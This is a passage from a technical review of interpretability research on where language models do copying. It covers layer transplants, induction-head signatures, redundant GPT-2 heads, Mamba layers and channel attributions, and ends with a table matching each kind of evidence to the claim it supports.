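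A recipient may therefore improve because it lost a layer that was hurting its performance. Deletion can't explain why the French model gained from English middle layers, because Lasbordes and colleagues deleted the same ten French layers when they copied in German or Chinese ones, and accuracy hardly changed. It also can't explain the gains in the Mamba recipients, which were new models with nothing useful or harmful to delete. Where no such comparison exists, researchers can skip the recipient's layer, or replace that layer's output with its average, without copying anything in. If the recipient improves just as much, the donor's layer didn't cause the improvement.

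Interference can also come from the donor. In Shinnick and colleagues' experiments, transferring only the copying donor's attention weights improved recall far more than transferring all of its weights. So a finding that a layer helps always applies to that layer in a particular setting.

### When signature and function come apart

The argument's second statement treats a structural signature as evidence of what a layer does. For induction heads, that signature is the prefix-matching score, which researchers can deliberately raise.

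In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained Transformers with 130 million, 500 million and one billion weights on natural text. In some runs, they also inserted strings of 20 random tokens, each followed by a copy of itself. At the start of training, these repeated strings preceded about half of the texts, and this share fell steadily to zero. All runs at a given model size used the same amount of compute.

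The inserted strings reliably increased induction-head activity, but the models didn't become consistently better at learning from examples in the prompt. On 14 standard tests, the best variant with inserted strings averaged 22.5%, 23.9% and 24.3% at the three sizes, compared with 22.7%, 23.6% and 24.2% for natural text alone. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or picking an item from a list, the largest model did best when trained only on natural text.

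Sabry and Belz then removed the top 2% of heads in each layer by induction score. These layers have 12 to 24 heads, so this presumably means one head per layer. Performance fell more than when they removed random heads. The relative drop was largest in the models trained on natural text alone, so the models with more induction activity depended less on their strongest induction heads. Sabry and Belz conclude that eliciting a mechanism doesn't make it "load-bearing", meaning that the model's performance need not depend on it.

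The study's tests measured learning from examples, which is a broader ability than copying, so the result is weak evidence about whether the extra heads copy. Average scores in the low twenties also make differences hard to detect, since guessing already earns 25% on some of the multiple-choice tests. An early benefit could also have disappeared during training, because even the smallest models trained on 2.6 billion tokens, far beyond the point at which the advantage of Fittschen and colleagues' English donor had faded. The study is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that more induction heads make a better model than against the claim that induction heads copy.

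Conversely, a part can matter without having the signature. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer, attention-only Transformer. Its input contained pairs of images, each labeled with which image ranked higher, followed by a repeat of one pair. The model could answer by finding the earlier pair and copying its label. For each head in the second layer, they measured induction strength, the attention to the correct label minus the average attention to the wrong ones.

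Removing head 4 seriously damaged the model, even though the head had low induction strength. Removing any other head in that layer made little difference. A search based on induction strength would have missed head 4.

But a second test partly supports the signature. Geerts and colleagues removed every head in the layer except head 4 and one other, and repeated this for each possible partner. Accuracy rose with the partner's induction strength. (The plot's caption gives head 0 as the head they always kept, but the text gives head 4.) So the score did identify heads that could do the matching. It missed head 4 because that head seems to pass on information the others need. Copying here requires head 4 and any one of several matching heads. A signature can therefore be a good guide to what a part can do without showing what the model would lose if that part were removed.

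### Spare parts

Even if a part helps, has the right signature and copies in the donor, other parts may do the same. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) measured how far copying in GPT-2 extends beyond its best-known heads. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads in 12 layers.

The study begins with the weights alone. For each pair of heads in different layers, it computes

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

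where W is the matrix through which the earlier head writes to the residual stream, R is a matrix through which the later head reads from it, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A high C means that the later head reads the directions in which the earlier one writes. Wang kept the 1,051 most exceptional of 28,512 possible connections and used a standard algorithm to divide the connected heads into groups. One group of 30 heads contained all five of the heads with the highest induction scores.

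To measure copying, Wang showed the model 128 random tokens twice and subtracted the average loss on the second showing from that on the first. This copying gain was 12.4 nats in the intact model. The table shows how much of it disappeared when selected heads could output only their average.

| Disabled heads | Number | Copying gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% |
| Previous-token head | 1 | 1.9% |
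| Rest of the group | 24 | 13.5% |
| Previous-token head and rest of the group | 25 | 72.9% |
| Whole group | 30 | 94.7% |
| Random heads from the same layers (median) | 30 | 1.9% |

Disabling the previous-token head lowers performance by 1.9% and disabling the 24 other heads lowers it by 13.5%, but disabling all 25 lowers it by 72.9%. The heads must be compensating for each other. If only the previous-token head had been disabled, it would have seemed almost irrelevant, even though such heads supply the information that induction heads use for matching.

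The percentages also depend on the scale. Without the five induction heads, the loss on the second showing rises from 0.21 to 7.65 nats, which means the typical probability of the right token falls from 81% to about 0.05%. By most practical standards the model can no longer copy, although it has kept 39% of its gain when measured in nats.

The same five-head test had very different results in larger models. Disabling the top five induction heads reduced the copying gain by only 4.7% in GPT-2-medium and 3.6% in GPT-2-large, and both models still gave the right token a typical probability of about 55%. In GPT-2-medium, disabling the whole group of 47 heads reduced the gain by 93.4%, compared with 2.0% for random heads. In GPT-2-large, the group had 184 heads, and even disabling random sets of that size reduced the gain by 20% or more.

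Copying could still have a location, just a wider one. That seems right for the smallest GPT-2, where the group contains about a fifth of the heads and random sets of the same size hardly matter. The claim becomes weaker as the group grows. In Pythia-2.8B, the group contains 443 of the 1,024 heads (43%), which doesn't narrow the location down much.

Redundancy affects removal tests more than transplants. Copying one of several interchangeable parts into another model may be enough to improve it, even if removing that part from the donor does no harm. For example, six layers from UltraMedical gave its parent model most of UltraMedical's advantage, but UltraMedical did just as well without them.

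### Copying can move

Where a model copies also depends on what else its architecture offers. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, added a copying component at the output of Transformers and other language models, then trained them from scratch. The component compares the final vector at the current position with the final vectors at earlier positions and produces a set of attention weights. The probability of copying a given token is the total weight on the positions where that token occurred. The model then mixes this with its ordinary prediction,

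p = (1 − λ) p_ordinary + λ p_copy

and learns for itself how large λ should be at each step.

Models with the new component retrieve better, even though it makes up only about 0.5% of a model with 1.7 billion weights. To test retrieval, Godey and Artzi hid a seven-digit number in filler text of up to 64,000 tokens. With the component, average retrieval rose from 49.7% to 54.8% in models with full attention, and from 14.3% to 99.4% in models whose layers attend only to the last 256 tokens. Yet the models with the component relied on fewer induction heads in their ordinary layers, so ranking the models by their induction heads would put the better copiers below the worse ones. The drop in induction heads suggests that the component had taken over some of the copying from the ordinary layers.

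The component is itself a kind of attention head, so arguably the mechanism stayed much the same and only its location changed. But that location is specific to one trained network and may not carry over to a network with a different design. Fittschen and colleagues' runs from random weights showed that it may not even carry over to a network trained from a different random start.

In the same study, ordinary Transformers failed even a simple copying task when the vocabulary was large. Godey and Artzi trace this to the output matrix, which is outside the layers and has to compress the training signal for tens of thousands of tokens into a much shorter vector. Any layer's score in a transplant experiment therefore depends partly on components that weren't transplanted. A recipient could fail to learn copying because of its output matrix and vocabulary, even if the transplanted layers suit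 the task.

### Different methods name different layers

If this family of Mamba models did its copying in layer 31, other methods should find that layer too. Two studies have traced related abilities inside pretrained Mamba models.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, studied induction in mamba-130m, which has 24 layers. (The GPT-2 map is by someone else.) Their prompts contained a token A followed by B, and later A again, so the model should predict B. They took one layer's state just before the second A and replaced it with that layer's state from a prompt in which a different token had followed A. They let the change affect the output, but not through other layers' states. Layer 17 had by far the largest effect, layer 20 had a weaker one, and the other layers mostly didn't matter.

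They then found that B enters layer 17's state one position late, at the token after B, where the layer's convolution gathers information about both A and B. This resembles the shift Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found in layer 39 of mamba-370m.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also ran a stronger test on layer 39 than removing it. They subtracted the average vector for one name from the input to the layer's state space part and added the average vector for another. The model then preferred the substituted name more than 95% of the time. This is good evidence that the layer carries the name the model is about to give, at least in these sentences.

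| Model | Task | Test | Layers that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| mamba-130m (24 layers) | Induction | Replace a layer's state | 17, then 20 |
| mamba-370m (48 layers) | Missing name | Disable or alter a whole layer | 0 and 39 |
| mamba-370m (48 layers) | Missing name | Restore movement between positions | 39 and 15 |
| Almost certainly mamba-370m | Copying random strings | Fill a new model and train it | 31 |

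No other test in the table picks out layer 31. The two models' layer numbers aren't directly comparable, but depth gives a rough guide. Wang and colleagues found that features in a 12-layer Pythia tended to have their closest match at about twice the layer number in the 24-layer Mamba. If the same holds when a Mamba's depth is doubled, layers 17 and 20 would correspond to about layers 34 and 40 in the larger model, which are three layers above 31 and one above 39. This is suggestive at best, since nobody has run the induction test on mamba-370m.

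The results in the table don't contradict each other, because the methods addressed different questions, on different tasks and partly different models. But methods can also give different results for a single model on a single task. Disabling layer 0 of mamba-370m ruins its performance on the missing-name task, yet layer 0 appeared in only 18% of the smallest sets of layers that had to move information between positions. This is probably because layer 0 mostly processes each token in place. Both results are correct, but calling layer 0 "important for the task" doesn't distinguish between processing tokens in place and moving information between them.

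Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, found a similar split in four Transformers that they fine-tuned for sentiment, translation and question answering. The layers that fine-tuning changed most were largely unrelated to those containing the components that most affected the answers. Fine-tuning on one task could also make a model worse at another, even when the two tasks relied on many of the same components.

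The same problem affects attempts to edit facts in a model. Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, is used to find the layers that carry a fact by corrupting the prompt and then restoring the layers' original activations. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that this method doesn't identify the best MLP layers to edit. Nguyen and colleagues cite the result as a warning that localisation need not predict the effect of changing a model.

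Causal tracing could still be right about where the information is. An edit only has to change the answer, which it can do by overriding the fact at a later layer. Finding the layer a model uses is therefore a different problem from finding the layer that is easiest to change. The experiment with 48 Mamba recipients tests which layer makes the best start for a new model, and that layer could differ from both.

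### Is a layer the right unit?

All of these comparisons assume that copying comes in whole layers. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, used a smaller unit, the channel. In their prompts one token recurs several times among random tokens, and the prompt ends with that token. A model that recalls the sequence gives extra probability to the tokens that followed it earlier. For state space models, they scored each channel by

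s = average of | u · ∂ log p / ∂u |

where u is the channel's contribution to its layer's output and p is the probability of the right token. The score estimates how much log p would change if the contribution disappeared. They then removed the highest-scoring channels or the same number of random ones. The table shows how much of the recall signal was lost, and a negative number means that the signal grew.

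| Model | Channels removed | Highest-scoring | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| mamba-130m | 1% | 67.8% | −91.7% |
| mamba-130m | 5% | 98.4% | 6.2% |
| mamba-130m | 10% | 94.2% | 58.3% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 1% | 11.2% | 35.7% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 5% | 92.6% | 11.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 10% | 90.4% | 38.5% |

When 5% of channels are removed, the difference between removing high-scoring channels and random ones is large in both models. The results at 1% are erratic. Removing random channels nearly doubled the signal in mamba-130m, and in Falcon-Mamba it did more harm than removing the high-scoring ones. The signal is weak even before any channels are removed, at a few chances in ten thousand for mamba-130m, so small disturbances can change it a lot. Bajaj and colleagues don't claim that these channels correspond one to one with induction heads.

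Wang and colleagues singled out layer 17 in the smaller model. One layer of 24 holds about 4% of the channels, so the important 5% could take up nearly all of layer 17 or be scattered across the whole network. The removal results are compatible with either. An easy way to find out would be to count how many of the high-scoring channels belong to layer 17. If most of them do, it makes sense to transplant a single layer. A transplanted layer would carry only a small piece of the recall mechanism, along with much unrelated machinery, if the channels are scattered.

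A unit can also span several layers. In six Transformers, Wang deleted two directions from the residual stream at the input of every layer. This removed 82% to 96% of the copying gain, while deleting two random directions removed at most 3%. In Pythia-6.9B, the two directions make up 0.05% of the stream's width.

A part of a model can be necessary for copying simply because it is necessary for almost everything. The damage to copying from deleting those two directions therefore doesn't show that copying is located in them. Deleting them also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.3 to 9.7 nats, depending on the model, and even the smallest increase more than tripled perplexity. Disabling the group of 30 heads in GPT-2 did about as much damage to copying but raised the loss on ordinary text by only 0.5 nats.

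Each layer reads from the residual stream and writes back to it, so researchers can move it as a block without deciding in advance which of its weights matter. This makes layers a convenient first unit for a search, but researchers need separate evidence to tell whether the network also organises copying by layer.

### What each kind of evidence permits

The wording of a claim can follow the test behind it. In this table, the claims become stronger from top to bottom.

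| Evidence | Wording it permits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The weights or attention map show the expected pattern | "Looks like a part that copies" | The band in layer 31's attention map |
| A recipient learns the task better from this part than from other pretrained parts | "A useful starting point for learning this task" | Layer 31 among the 48 Mamba layers |
| The benefit also disappears when the copied weights are shuffled | "Contains learned structure that helps with this task" | Attention weights from small donors, tested on recall |
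| The part helps a related model without retraining, and other donors' parts in the same place don't | "Enough to improve this recipient on this task" | English middle layers in the French model |
| Disabling the part harms the donor far more than disabling similar parts | "Necessary in this model on this task" | The five induction heads in the smallest GPT-2 |
| Disabling it also does little harm elsewhere | "Necessary mainly for this task" | The same five heads, which cost 0.09 nats on ordinary text |

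A part need not satisfy the rows in order. It can pass the removal test but fail as a transplant, as layer 0 of Fittschen and colleagues' donor nearly did, because it needs other parts that the recipient lacks. To show that a part is both sufficient and necessary, both tests must succeed for that part on the same task.

Each claim should also be reported with its conditions. These include the length of training for a recipient that trains after the transplant, and the scale of the score for a removal test, such as nats or the probability of the right token.

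Negative results support weaker conclusions than positive ones. If disabling a part does not harm copying, the part is not necessary on its own, but it may still do the copying whenever it is present. If a transplant fails, the part is not enough in that recipient, but it might still work with its usual embeddings, its neighbouring layers or a better learning rate.
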